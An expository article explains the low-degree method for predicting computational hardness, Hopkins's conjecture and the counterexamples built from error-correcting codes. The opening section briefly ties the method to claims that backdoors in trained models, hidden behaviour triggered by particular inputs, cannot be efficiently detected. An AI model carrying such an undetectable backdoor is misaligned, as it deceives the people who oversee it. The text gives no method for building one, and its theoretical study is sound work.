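# Counterexamples to the low-degree conjecture and how far low-degree hardness can be trusted

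## Detecting a hidden signal, and what low-degree polynomials measure

Researchers in theoretical computer science and statistics use the low-degree method to predict whether an efficient algorithm can find a signal hidden in random data. They calculate how well simple statistics, polynomials of low degree in the data, separate data containing a signal from pure noise. If these polynomials fail, they predict that every efficient algorithm will fail. This prediction is not a theorem, so the question is how much to trust claims of hardness based on it.

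Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, point to uses of the method well outside algorithm design, in statistics and in cryptography, where low-degree calculations support the hardness assumptions behind security analyses. The method's reliability also matters for claims that nobody could efficiently detect a backdoor in a trained model, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a particular trigger. Samuel Hopkins stated the method's prediction as a precise conjecture in his 2018 doctoral thesis, and Mao (2026) disproved its standard form in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*.

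### Null and planted data

The basic task is to decide which of two probability distributions produced a data set. Data from the null distribution contain no signal and are usually pure noise, while data from the planted distribution contain a signal. A distinguisher is an algorithm that takes one data set and outputs "null" or "planted". It can err by raising a false alarm on null data or by missing the signal in planted data.

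*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), a survey by Alexander Wein, sets out two standards of success. Strong detection requires both error probabilities to tend to zero as the data grow, while weak detection requires only that the distinguisher beat a coin toss by a margin that does not vanish. Most hardness claims in this literature concern strong detection because, according to *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira, 2019), weak detection is often trivial in high-dimensional problems, while strong detection typically becomes possible at the same signal strength as estimating the signal.

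The standard example is the planted clique. In the null distribution, a fair coin decides whether an edge joins each pair of $n$ vertices. The planted distribution starts with the same random graph, then picks $k$ vertices at random and joins every pair among them to form a clique. With unlimited computing time, detection is possible once $k$ is slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$, because a clique of that size almost never appears by chance. For a million vertices, this threshold is about 40. Exhaustive search is infeasible even for a clique of 45, since there are about $10^{214}$ sets of 45 vertices to check. The best known polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, need $k$ to be of order $\sqrt{n}$, or about 1,000 for a million vertices.

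Between 40 and 1,000, the signal is detectable in principle, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it, or whether one exists. According to Kunisky and colleagues, current techniques are not enough to prove that problems of this kind require more than polynomial time, even assuming P ≠ NP. Evidence for hardness therefore has to be indirect, and the low-degree method is one way to produce it.

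### The low-degree advantage

A polynomial of degree at most $D$ in the data is a weighted sum of products of at most $D$ entries each. In a graph, where the entries record which edges are present, the number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 and the number of triangles a polynomial of degree 3. To judge a polynomial $f$ as a detector, one compares its mean on planted data with its mean on null data and divides the gap by the size of its ordinary fluctuations under the null. The low-degree advantage is the largest value this ratio can take:

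$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)\;=\;\sup_{\deg f\le D}\;\frac{\left|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\right|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}$$

Here $P$ is the planted distribution, $Q$ is the null, and the supremum is over polynomials that are not constant under the null. For the planted clique, the number of edges alone gives a ratio of roughly $k^2/(\sqrt{2}\,n)$. With a million vertices, this ratio is 0.7 for a clique of 1,000 and about 0.001 for a clique of 45, so the clique starts to become detectable even from the edge count at about the size where the known algorithms begin to work.

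The supremum over all polynomials has a closed form. The likelihood ratio $L(x)=P(x)/Q(x)$ is how many times more probable a data set $x$ is under the planted distribution than under the null. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test answers "planted" when $L$ exceeds a threshold, in the sense that no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer signals. The likelihood ratio also converts planted averages into null averages, since $\mathbb{E}_P f=\mathbb{E}_Q[Lf]$ for any $f$.

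Now treat functions of the data as vectors, with $\mathbb{E}_Q[fg]$ as the inner product of $f$ and $g$ and $\|f\|=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[f^2]}$ as the length of $f$. Split $L$ into $L^{\le D}$, the closest polynomial of degree at most $D$, and a remainder orthogonal to every such polynomial. When $f$ itself has degree at most $D$, the remainder contributes nothing to $\mathbb{E}_Q[Lf]$, and the gap in means equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[(L^{\le D}-1)f]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps this gap at $\|L^{\le D}-1\|$ times the standard deviation of $f$, and the choice $f=L^{\le D}$ attains the cap. Hence

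$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)\;=\;\left\|L^{\le D}-1\right\|.$$

So the advantage is the length of the likelihood ratio after truncation to low degree, with the constant part removed. Hsieh and colleagues describe its square as a truncated version of the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Some authors instead report $\|L^{\le D}\|$, whose square is the squared advantage plus 1, so if either stays bounded, the other does too.

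Why should it matter whether the advantage stays bounded? The motivation comes from an older argument about tests with unlimited computing time. Let $A$ be the collection of data sets on which some test answers "planted". Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$P(A)=\mathbb{E}_Q[L\,\mathbf{1}_A]\le\|L\|\sqrt{Q(A)},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $\|L\|$ stays bounded as the data grow. If the false-alarm probability $Q(A)$ tends to zero, the probability $P(A)$ of catching the signal tends to zero with it, and strong detection is impossible by any test whatever. The low-degree method puts $L^{\le D}$ in the place of $L$ and "any efficient test" in the place of "any test". But the proof does not survive the substitution. It would need $\mathbf{1}_A$ to be a polynomial of degree at most $D$, and the yes-or-no output of a real algorithm hardly ever is one.

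*Computational Complexity of Statistics* explains that a bounded advantage rigorously rules out any polynomial of degree at most $D$ whose planted and null means differ by an amount that grows without bound relative to the polynomial's standard deviation under both distributions. A bounded advantage does not rule out every algorithm that computes a low-degree polynomial and then processes its value, for example by comparing it with a threshold.

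### Biased coins

For strings of bits the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$ and let the null distribution be $n$ fair, independent flips. For any set $S$ of positions, let $x_S$ be the product of the bits at those positions. Under the null, these products have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, and every polynomial in the bits is a weighted sum of them and a constant. The squared advantage is therefore

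$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}^2=\sum_{1\le|S|\le D}\left(\mathbb{E}_P\,x_S\right)^2.$$

Suppose the planted coins are independent but slightly loaded, so that each flip has mean $\delta$ instead of 0. There are $n$ sets of size one, and each contributes $\delta^2$ to the squared advantage, so the degree-1 advantage is $\delta\sqrt{n}$. The sum of the flips achieves this advantage. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.02$ (coins that land $+1$ with probability 0.51), the sum has mean 0 under the null distribution and 200 under the planted one, with a standard deviation of about 100 under both, so the advantage is $200/100=2$.

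With an advantage of 2, a distinguisher that outputs "planted" when the sum exceeds 100 errs about 16% of the time on each kind of data, which is weak detection. Strong detection requires $\delta\sqrt{n}$ to grow without limit. A million flips with the same bias give an advantage of 20, and a distinguisher with its threshold halfway between the two means then almost never errs.

A set of size $d$ contributes $\delta^{2d}$ to the squared advantage, so with 10,000 flips the advantage rises from 2 at degree 1 to about 3.5 at degree 2 and about 7.3 when every degree is allowed. Yet no test improves on a threshold for the sum, because the likelihood ratio depends on the flips only through their sum and grows with it. The larger advantages come from polynomials that take very large values on a small share of planted data sets. Because an advantage is a ratio of a gap to a spread, it does not determine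 an error rate. Still, in this example strong detection is impossible exactly when the full advantage stays bounded. The square of the full advantage is $(1+\delta^2)^n-1$, which stays bounded exactly when $\delta\sqrt{n}$ does.

### Even parity

Suppose the null distribution stays the same, but the planted string is now uniformly random among the strings with an even number of $-1$s, so that the product of all $n$ bits is always $+1$. Any $n-1$ of the bits are fair, independent coin flips, since the remaining bit can always make the count even. A distribution on bit strings is called $D$-wise uniform if every set of at most $D$ bits is distributed like fair, independent coin flips, so even-parity strings are $(n-1)$-wise uniform. Mao notes that against a uniform null, $D$-wise uniformity is equivalent to zero advantage through degree $D$, because it makes every term in the sum above zero.

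So the advantage is exactly zero through degree $n-1$. At degree $n$ there is one new term, the product of all the bits, which raises the advantage to 1. Computing that product takes one pass over the data. Every planted string has even parity, but so do half of all null strings, so checking one string gives only weak detection. If the data instead consist of 20 independent strings, all of even parity under the planted distribution, then null data pass all 20 checks with probability $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million. With a growing number of strings, this test achieves strong detection and takes little computation, yet the advantage is still zero through degree $n-1$.

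Even the sum of the bits can reveal the planting. When $n=100$, a planted string has an even number of $-1$s, so its sum is always a multiple of 4, whereas half of all null strings have a sum that is not. The sum is a polynomial of degree 1, and its mean, variance and all other moments up to the 99th are the same under both distributions. Hsieh and colleagues make the general point that even when the means of polynomials match, some other statistic of a low-degree polynomial may still distinguish the distributions.

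Parity is a toy example, but the same thing happens in a problem that computer scientists study seriously. Consider $m$ equations in $n$ unknown bits, each giving the parity of some of the unknowns. In the null version the right-hand sides are coin flips. In the planted version they come from a secret assignment of the unknowns, so the system has a solution. When $m$ is well above $n$, a system with random right-hand sides almost never has a solution, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can tell the two versions apart in polynomial time. Yet Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that for random equations the advantage is zero up to a degree proportional to $n$. Low-degree failure therefore does not imply hardness without further conditions.

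### Adding noise

The usual repair is to add noise. Resampling noise replaces each entry of the data, independently with probability $\varepsilon$, by a fresh draw from the null distribution. This leaves the distribution of null data unchanged. In planted data, a product of $d$ bits keeps its original value if none of the bits is redrawn, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^d$, and otherwise becomes a fair coin flip. The mean of every degree-$d$ product is therefore multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^d$. Chen and Li (2026) write in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* that noise damps the high-degree information that the low-degree calculation leaves out, and largely preserves the low-degree structure that it measures.

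Noise affects the two examples very differently. Let $\varepsilon=0.1$. The sum of the coin flips has degree 1, so its advantage falls only from 2 to 1.8, and about 2,300 additional flips make up the loss. The parity of 100 bits has degree 100, so its mean falls from 1 to $0.9^{100}$, about 0.00003. Recovering an advantage of 1 by adding up parities would take about 1.4 billion strings. The trick with multiples of 4 also fails, since the noisy count of $-1$s is odd almost exactly half the time. With a small fraction of the right-hand sides corrupted, the planted linear system typically has no solution either. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, observe that Gaussian elimination then no longer helps and that the low-degree prediction of hardness seems to hold again.

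The efficient algorithms known to beat the low-degree prediction relied on exact algebraic relations among many entries at once, and a little noise destroyed those relations. Statistics such as sums and counts of small subgraphs lose only a constant factor under the same noise. This contrast made a general conjecture plausible. If every efficient algorithm that tolerates noise were essentially a statistic of this robust kind, then whenever low-degree polynomials failed, the problem would be hard on noisy data.

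Hopkins also required the planted distribution to be permutation invariant, meaning that relabelling the $n$ underlying items leaves it unchanged. For a graph the items are the vertices, and the planted clique qualifies because its members are a random set. According to Buhai and colleagues, the condition is meant to exclude algorithms that exploit a few special rows or columns of the data. How much it excludes depends on the kind of data. If the items are the bits of a single string, any reordering of the bits must leave the distribution unchanged, so a test need only look at their sum, a fact that Hsieh and colleagues use. For a graph, invariance under relabelling the vertices is a much weaker condition. Four vertices have 24 relabellings, while the six possible edges between them have 720 reorderings, and graphs with the same number of edges can differ in many other ways.

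Noise shrinks each high-degree term, but there are so many of them that together they can still carry information. For example, if a graph on a million vertices contains a clique of 60 and a tenth of all pairs are resampled, about 95% of the pairs inside the clique are still joined. A random graph almost never contains a set of 60 vertices that dense, so exhaustive search would still find the clique. Hopkins conjectured that in symmetric, noisy problems with bounded advantage, no polynomial-time algorithm can use the remaining information to achieve strong detection.

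## 2017 to 2018: how the low-degree conjecture arose and what it says

Hopkins's conjecture grew out of work on the planted clique problem, where the simplest distinguisher counts edges. A random graph on 10,000 vertices, in which each of the 49,995,000 pairs is joined with probability 1/2, has about 25 million edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,535. A clique of 100 vertices contains 4,950 pairs, about half of which would have been edges anyway, so planting it adds about 2,475 edges, or 0.7 standard deviations. A distinguisher with its threshold halfway between the two means then errs on about 36% of graphs with a planted clique and about 36% of graphs without one. Planting a clique of 300 vertices adds about 22,400 edges, more than six standard deviations, and the same kind of distinguisher errs on fewer than one graph in a thousand.

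Edge counting therefore becomes useful at clique sizes of order $\sqrt{n}$, here 100, while the information limit lies near $2\log_2 n$, here about 27. Better polynomial-time algorithms have improved only the constant in front of $\sqrt{n}$. According to *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (Barak, Hopkins and colleagues, 2016), they work for cliques of size $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ with any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. An algorithm can gain such a constant by guessing a few members of the clique and keeping only their common neighbours. Each correct guess halves the number of remaining vertices but keeps the rest of the clique, so six guesses allow a clique about eight times smaller. But trying every group of $s$ vertices multiplies the running time by up to $n^s$. To reach cliques of size $n^{0.4}$, $s$ would have to grow like $\log n$, and the running time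 would no longer be polynomial.

### Sum-of-squares and pseudo-calibration

Nobody could prove that every polynomial-time algorithm fails below $\sqrt{n}$, so researchers tried to prove it for one powerful family of algorithms at a time. One such family is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a series of increasingly strong convex relaxations. Each relaxation replaces a hard search with an easier one over a larger set of candidates. For cliques, let $x_i$ be 1 if vertex $i$ belongs to the clique and 0 otherwise. A clique of size $k$ then satisfies $x_i^2=x_i$ for every vertex, $x_ix_j=0$ for every pair without an edge, and $\sum_i x_i=k$.

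The degree-$d$ relaxation searches for a pseudo-expectation $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}$, a rule that assigns a number to every polynomial in the $x_i$ of degree at most $d$, as if averaging the polynomial over some distribution of cliques. The rule must be linear, assign 1 to the constant 1, satisfy the three equations, and assign every square a nonnegative value. The search takes time $n^{O(d)}$. If no such rule exists, the graph has no clique of size $k$.

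One shows that the relaxation fails by constructing such a rule for graphs with no clique of that size. Barak and colleagues did so for random graphs, with $k$ as large as $n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$ for some constant $c$. For any fixed $d$, the exponent tends to $1/2$ as $n$ grows, so no relaxation of fixed degree can certify that a random graph lacks a clique of nearly $\sqrt{n}$ vertices, although its largest clique has only about $2\log_2 n$. Earlier bounds for general $d$ had left open the possibility that polynomial-time versions of sum-of-squares could find cliques of size $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$.

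Earlier authors had mostly guessed their pseudo-expectations. Barak and colleagues derived theirs from a principle that they named pseudo-calibration. They imagine that Alice draws a graph with a planted clique and sends it to Bob, who must estimate, say, the probability that vertex 17 belongs to the clique. With unlimited time Bob finds the clique and answers 0 or 1. With little time he can answer $k/n$, and do slightly better by raising his estimate for vertices with many neighbours. His estimates are calibrated if they are right on average. If Bob also cannot tell planted graphs from random ones, his estimates should have the same averages on random graphs:

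$$\mathbb{E}_{G\sim Q}\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G[f(G,x)]=\mathbb{E}_{(G,x)\sim P}\,f(G,x)$$

Barak and colleagues require this equation for every $f$ that is a low-degree polynomial in both the edges of $G$ and the variables $x_i$, which nearly determines $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G$. *Machinery for Proving Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds on Certification Problems* (2020) points out that the resulting $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G$ automatically satisfies, exactly or approximately, the polynomial equations that hold under the planted distribution. The hard part is to prove that it never assigns a negative value to a square.

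The low-degree advantage appears when $f$ depends only on the graph, so that $f=g(G)$. By linearity, $g(G)$ can be taken outside $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G$, and the equation becomes $\mathbb{E}_Q[\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G[1]\,g(G)]=\mathbb{E}_P[g(G)]$ for every low-degree $g$. The truncated likelihood ratio $L^{\le D}$ is the low-degree polynomial with this property, so $\tilde{\mathbb{E}}_G[1]=L^{\le D}(G)$. But a pseudo-expectation must assign 1 the value 1, so the construction works only if $L^{\le D}$ stays close to 1 on random graphs, where its standard deviation is the low-degree advantage. Buhai and colleagues describe a vanishing advantage as the necessary first step in several sum-of-squares lower bounds. A vanishing advantage is usually much easier to check than the condition on squares, and from 2017 researchers began to use it as evidence of hardness in its own right.

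### Why the degree should be about log n

Two papers from 2017 made this shift explicit. One, Hopkins and Steurer's *Bayesian estimation from few samples*, studied community detection, where the vertices of a sparse random graph belong to hidden groups and members of the same group are more likely to be joined. Suppose the graph has $n$ vertices, divided into $q$ equal groups, and average degree $d$. Two vertices are joined with probability $(1+(1-\frac1q)\varepsilon)\frac dn$ if they share a group and $(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{q})\frac dn$ if they do not. Statistical physicists had predicted in 2011 that efficient algorithms can recover information about the groups only when $d$ exceeds $q^2/\varepsilon^2$, the Kesten–Stigum threshold. If there are two groups and an edge is three times as likely within a group as between groups, then $\varepsilon=1$ and the threshold is an average degree of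 4.

Hopkins and Steurer showed that low-degree polynomials succeed above this threshold and fail below it. Kunisky and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that the method can find a sharp threshold, with the correct constant as well as the correct order of growth.

The polynomials in this work typically have degree of order $\log n$. Spectral algorithms, which look for a signal in the leading eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data, illustrate why. A standard way to find this eigenvector is to multiply a random vector by the matrix repeatedly. After $t$ multiplications, each coordinate of the result is a polynomial of degree $t$ in the entries of the matrix. If the largest eigenvalue exceeds the others by a constant factor, each multiplication strengthens the leading direction relative to the others by at least that factor. The random vector starts with an overlap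 of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the leading direction, so on the order of $\log n$ multiplications are enough.

A polynomial of degree $\log n$ can have about $n^{\log n}$ terms, too many to evaluate one by one in polynomial time. Repeated multiplication avoids writing out the terms, and Hopkins and Steurer used colour coding to evaluate their polynomials approximately in polynomial time. A test of constant degree would therefore miss algorithms that people use.

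*The power of sum-of-squares for detecting hidden structures* (2017), by Hopkins, Steurer and four others, showed that for a wide class of planted problems, spectral algorithms that use the eigenvalues of matrices with low-degree polynomial entries match the guarantees of sum-of-squares. Sum-of-squares had often given the best known polynomial-time results for such problems. If low-degree polynomials could match both kinds of algorithm, the failure of these polynomials was a much stronger sign of hardness than the failure of a few simple statistics like the edge count.

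### Conjecture 2.2.4

Hopkins's 2018 thesis turned the pattern into a formal statement, Conjecture 2.2.4, which Holmgren and Wein restate. The data have one entry for every group of $r$ items out of $n$, where $r$ is fixed. With $r=1$ the data form a list, and with $r=2$ they form a graph or a symmetric matrix. Each entry comes from a finite set or is a real number. There are four assumptions:

1. Under the null distribution $Q$, the entries are independent.
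2. The planted distribution $P$ is permutation invariant, so relabelling the $n$ items does not change it.
3. The low-degree advantage of $P$ over $Q$ stays bounded through degree $D=(\log n)^{1+c}$, for some constant $c>0$.
4. The distinguisher receives planted data only after resampling noise has acted on them at a fixed rate $\varepsilon>0$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows.

Write $T_\varepsilon P$ for the noisy planted distribution. Hopkins conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm then achieves strong detection. In symbols, for every $\varepsilon>0$ and every polynomial-time test $t$ there is some $\eta>0$ such that, for all large enough $n$,

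$$\tfrac12\Pr_{Q}[t=\text{planted}]+\tfrac12\Pr_{T_\varepsilon P}[t=\text{null}]\;\ge\;\eta.$$

Restatements differ slightly on the third assumption. Buhai and colleagues require the advantage to be bounded, while Hsieh and colleagues require it to tend to zero. The degree bound $(\log n)^{1+c}$ eventually exceeds any constant multiple of $\log n$, so it covers the degrees that ordinary spectral algorithms need.

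The conclusion concerns strong detection only, since a bounded advantage is compatible with weak detection, as with the loaded coins of the previous section.

### Hypothesis 2.1.5

The thesis also contains a broader and less formal claim, Hypothesis 2.1.5, which matches every degree to a running time. A polynomial of degree $D$ in $n$ variables has up to roughly $n^D$ terms, so evaluating it directly takes about $n^D$ steps. Under the hypothesis, polynomials of degree $D$ are as powerful as all noise-tolerant algorithms that run in time about $n^D$, up to factors of $\log n$ in the exponent. In Buhai and colleagues' version, a bounded advantage through degree $D$ rules out strong detection in time $n^{D/\mathrm{polylog}(n)}$, where $\mathrm{polylog}(n)$ is some fixed power of $\log n$.

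If the advantage stays bounded through degree $\sqrt{n}$, Conjecture 2.2.4 rules out only polynomial-time algorithms, while Hypothesis 2.1.5 rules out every algorithm faster than $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A quasi-polynomial algorithm with running time $n^{\log n}$ would therefore refute the hypothesis but not the conjecture. This is why, for entries from a finite set, a counterexample could refute the hypothesis in 2025 while the conjecture was not refuted until July 2026. For real-valued entries with resampling noise, Holmgren and Wein had already refuted the conjecture in 2020.

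Later authors often use "Hopkins's conjecture" to mean the broader claim. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, states it in that form and uses low-degree calculations to predict exponential running times. In one example, an $n\times n$ matrix of Gaussian noise contains a hidden square block of side about $n^{0.7}$ whose entries have mean $n^{-0.3}$ instead of 0. The calculation suggests that locating the block takes time about $\exp(n^{0.6})$, and the best known algorithms take about that long.

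### Planted clique at higher degrees

Does the clique problem stay hard for polynomials that look at more than single edges? Write each pair of vertices as $+1$ if an edge joins it and $-1$ if not. For a set $S$ of pairs touching $v$ vertices, the product of the entries has mean 1 if the clique contains all $v$ vertices and mean 0 otherwise. The clique contains them with probability about $(k/n)^v$, so

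$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}^2\;\approx\;\sum_{1\le |S|\le D}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v(S)}.$$

There are about $n^v/v!$ ways to choose $v$ vertices and at most $2^{v(v-1)/2}$ graphs on them. All the graphs on $v$ vertices together therefore contribute at most about

$$\left(\frac{k^2}{n}\right)^{v}\frac{2^{v(v-1)/2}}{v!}.$$

For $k=n^{0.4}$ the first factor is $n^{-0.2v}$. Each extra vertex divides this factor by $n^{0.2}$, and the growing number of graphs offsets this only when $v$ is of order $\log n$. A graph on that many vertices can have on the order of $(\log n)^2$ edges. If the degree stays well below $(\log n)^2$, graphs with more vertices must be sparse, and there are too few of them to matter. Accordingly, *Computational Complexity of Statistics* gives a theorem that low-degree polynomials fail on cliques well below $\sqrt{n}$ up to degree about $(\log n)^2$, which is above the degree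 that Conjecture 2.2.4 requires when $c<1$.

Exhaustive search for a planted clique takes quasi-polynomial time, about $n^{\log n}$, because it is enough to look for cliques slightly larger than $2\log_2 n$. Taken literally, "degree $D$ means time $n^D$" would give $n^{(\log n)^2}$. These running times are consistent only because Hypothesis 2.1.5 is stated only up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

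The conjecture also does not cover the planted clique problem as people usually pose it. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* notes that this problem does not meet Hopkins's noise condition, since every pair inside the clique is joined. With noise, a pair inside the clique is joined with probability $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the clique becomes an unusually dense subgraph. Anyone can add this noise to a clean graph, so an algorithm for the noisy problem also solves the clean one. But an algorithm for the clean problem may not solve the noisy one, so a proof that the noisy problem is hard would not show that the clean one is. Applying the prediction to exact cliques relies on the looser low-degree heuristic.

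### Linear equations and the need for noise

Random linear equations modulo 2 show what would go wrong if Hopkins had left out the noise. Suppose the parity equations of the previous section have 10,000 unknown bits and there are 20,000 equations, each involving a random subset of the unknowns. The left-hand sides are fixed and known, and only the right-hand sides differ between null and planted data.

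Suppose each right-hand side is written as $+1$ or $-1$, and the right-hand sides of some set of equations are multiplied together. In planted data, this product averages to zero over the secret assignment unless the left-hand sides cancel, meaning that every unknown appears an even number of times in the set. A given set cancels with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$, and counting the possible sets shows that probably no set of fewer than about 2,200 equations cancels. If none does, the advantage is exactly zero through that degree, which grows in proportion to the number of unknowns.

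Gaussian elimination finds large cancelling sets without searching for them, by adding equations together to remove one unknown at a time. Once it has removed all 10,000 unknowns, at least 10,000 rows have nothing left on the left-hand side. In planted data all of these rows are $0=0$, while in null data about half are $0=1$, and the chance that none is $0=1$ is at most $2^{-10{,}000}$. The algorithm therefore achieves strong detection in polynomial time, even though low-degree polynomials detect no difference between planted and null data.

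Now suppose 1% of the right-hand sides are wrong. Each of the final rows typically combines about 5,000 of the original equations, and it becomes $0=0$ only if an even number of those are wrong. The probability of this exceeds one half by less than $10^{-43}$, so the rows look like coin flips. One could instead pick 10,000 equations at random, solve them as if all were correct, and test the solution on the rest. But all 10,000 are correct with probability only $0.99^{10{,}000}$, so this would take more than $10^{43}$ attempts.

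Researchers had already met this exception in the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s to simplify the design of noise-tolerant learning algorithms. An algorithm in this model sees only approximate averages over the data, never individual examples. Almost every efficiently learnable class of functions turned out to be learnable this way. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* names parities, learned by Gaussian elimination, as the only known exception. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) later formally connected statistical queries to low-degree polynomials in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*. It was natural to suppose that noise would remove the exception for low-degree polynomials too.

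Hopkins had less direct evidence that permutation invariance was needed. According to Holmgren and Wein, Hopkins remarked in the thesis that no counterexample was known even without it. The first counterexamples, found in 2020, used error-correcting codes, which give each position in the data a fixed role. The conjecture also assumes an independent null, which has no structure, so that any structure a distinguisher finds must come from the planting. Buhai and colleagues point out that many later applications drop this assumption.

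### Why people believed it

By 2020 low-degree predictions had matched the best known algorithms on many problems. Holmgren and Wein list planted clique, sparse PCA, random constraint satisfaction, community detection, and detecting a hidden direction in a noisy matrix or tensor (an array with three or more indices). Hsieh and colleagues add planted colourings, dense subgraphs and planted vectors in random subspaces, among others.

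The method reproduced large gaps of quite different forms. In planted $k$-SAT, an assignment of $n$ true-or-false variables is hidden in random clauses of $k$ variables each, all consistent with it. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems* (2013) explains that about $n\log n$ clauses identify the assignment, while for some clause distributions the best known efficient algorithms need $n^{k/2}$. With a million variables and $k=3$, these are roughly 14 million and a billion clauses. In one version of sparse PCA, where the hidden direction has $\ell$ non-zero coordinates, Hsieh and colleagues state that the signal strength must be about $\sqrt{\ell}$ in principle and about $\ell$ for known algorithms.

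A single calculation gave the right answer in all these cases, although people had developed the algorithms separately and by different methods. In community detection it even gave the right constant. Gaussian elimination did better than predicted only on exact equations. The 2020 counterexamples from error-correcting codes tolerated noise, but one lacked permutation invariance and the other relied on storing a large block of data in each real number. Buhai and colleagues add that people came to treat the lack of any counterexample for binary data under Hopkins's full conditions as an argument for the conjecture.

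This is good evidence that the method summarises what known algorithms can do. It is weaker evidence about algorithms that nobody has found, because hardness beyond the threshold is unproved in most of these problems. The listed problems were also ones researchers had studied for their own sake, with signals such as cliques, communities and sparse directions. But Conjecture 2.2.4 covers every distribution that meets its conditions, including any designed to defeat low-degree polynomials while leaving a signal that an efficient algorithm can decode.

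## 2020: the first counterexamples, from error-correcting codes

In April 2020, Holmgren and Wein constructed two planted distributions that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from the null distribution but a polynomial-time algorithm can, even after resampling noise is applied. Both hide a random codeword of an error-correcting code. Such codes make it possible to recover messages from corrupted copies, so a fast decoder is an efficient algorithm designed to tolerate noise. One distribution is over bit strings and is not permutation-invariant, and the other is a permutation-invariant distribution over lists of real numbers.

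### Codes and their checks

A code of length $n$ is a set of strings of $n$ symbols, called codewords. A sender encodes a message as a codeword, noise changes some of the symbols, and a decoder tries to recover the codeword. The distance of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. If the distance is $d$, a string with fewer than $d/2$ errors is closer to the right codeword than to any other, so the decoder can in principle recover that codeword. Recovery may still be slow, because a long code has too many codewords to check one by one.

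A binary code is linear if adding two codewords modulo 2, position by position, always gives another codeword. One can describe such a code by its checks, the sets of positions in which every codeword has an even number of 1s. The code's dual distance is the size of the smallest nonempty check.

*Essential Coding Theory* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2026) begins with two ways to protect a four-bit message. The parity code appends a fifth bit that makes the number of 1s even. Its only nonempty check contains all five positions, so its dual distance is 5. But its distance is only 2, so it cannot correct even one error. The repetition code writes each bit three times, so a majority vote corrects any single error. However, any two copies of the same bit form a check, so the dual distance is 2 and a degree-2 polynomial can detect the code by comparing copies.

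The Hamming code of 1950 corrects a single error and has a larger dual distance than the repetition code. It follows the message bits $a,b,c,d$ with three more bits, $a+b+d$, $a+c+d$ and $b+c+d$, all modulo 2, so the message 1011 becomes 1011010. If noise flips the third bit, the result is 1001010. The equation for the fifth bit still holds, but the equations for the sixth and seventh fail. Only the third bit appears in both failed equations and not in the other, so the decoder flips it back. Each of the seven positions appears in a different combination of equations, so the decoder can locate any single error. Adding the three equations together in different combinations gives four more, and all seven involve exactly four positions, so the dual distance is 4.

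### Why a few symbols of a random codeword reveal nothing

If a linear code has dual distance $d$, then any $d-1$ symbols of a uniformly random codeword are independent and uniformly random. Holmgren and Wein give a short proof of this standard fact from coding theory, and all the later counterexamples built on codes use some form of it.

Write each codeword as $xG$, where the message $x$ is a row of $k$ symbols and $G$ is a fixed $k\times n$ matrix. Choose a set $S$ of at most $d-1$ positions, and let $G_S$ consist of the columns of $G$ at those positions. If some of these columns added up to zero, the corresponding symbols would add up to zero in every codeword. They would form a check with fewer than $d$ positions, which the dual distance rules out. So the columns of $G_S$ are linearly independent, and the map $x\mapsto xG_S$ reaches every pattern of symbols on $S$. It reaches each pattern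 equally often, because the messages that produce a given pattern are a shifted copy of those that produce all zeros. A uniformly random message therefore produces a uniformly random pattern on $S$.

The same proof works for symbols from any finite field, a finite set with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A check is then a weighted sum of symbols that equals zero in every codeword.

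When the bits of a random codeword are written as $\pm1$, the product of the bits in a set of positions has mean 1 if the set is a check and 0 otherwise. The squared low-degree advantage of a random codeword over fair coin flips is therefore the number of nonempty checks with at most $D$ positions. For the Hamming code, the advantage is zero through degree 3 and $\sqrt7\approx2.6$ from degree 4 on.

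The planted linear equations from the previous sections are an example of the same construction. Their right-hand sides form a random codeword of a random linear code, and the sets of equations whose left-hand sides cancel are the code's checks. Gaussian elimination can recognise an exact codeword but cannot correct errors. Nobody knows an efficient decoder for random linear codes at a constant error rate. Holmgren and Wein used codes that can be decoded efficiently at a constant error rate.

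### Bit strings without symmetry

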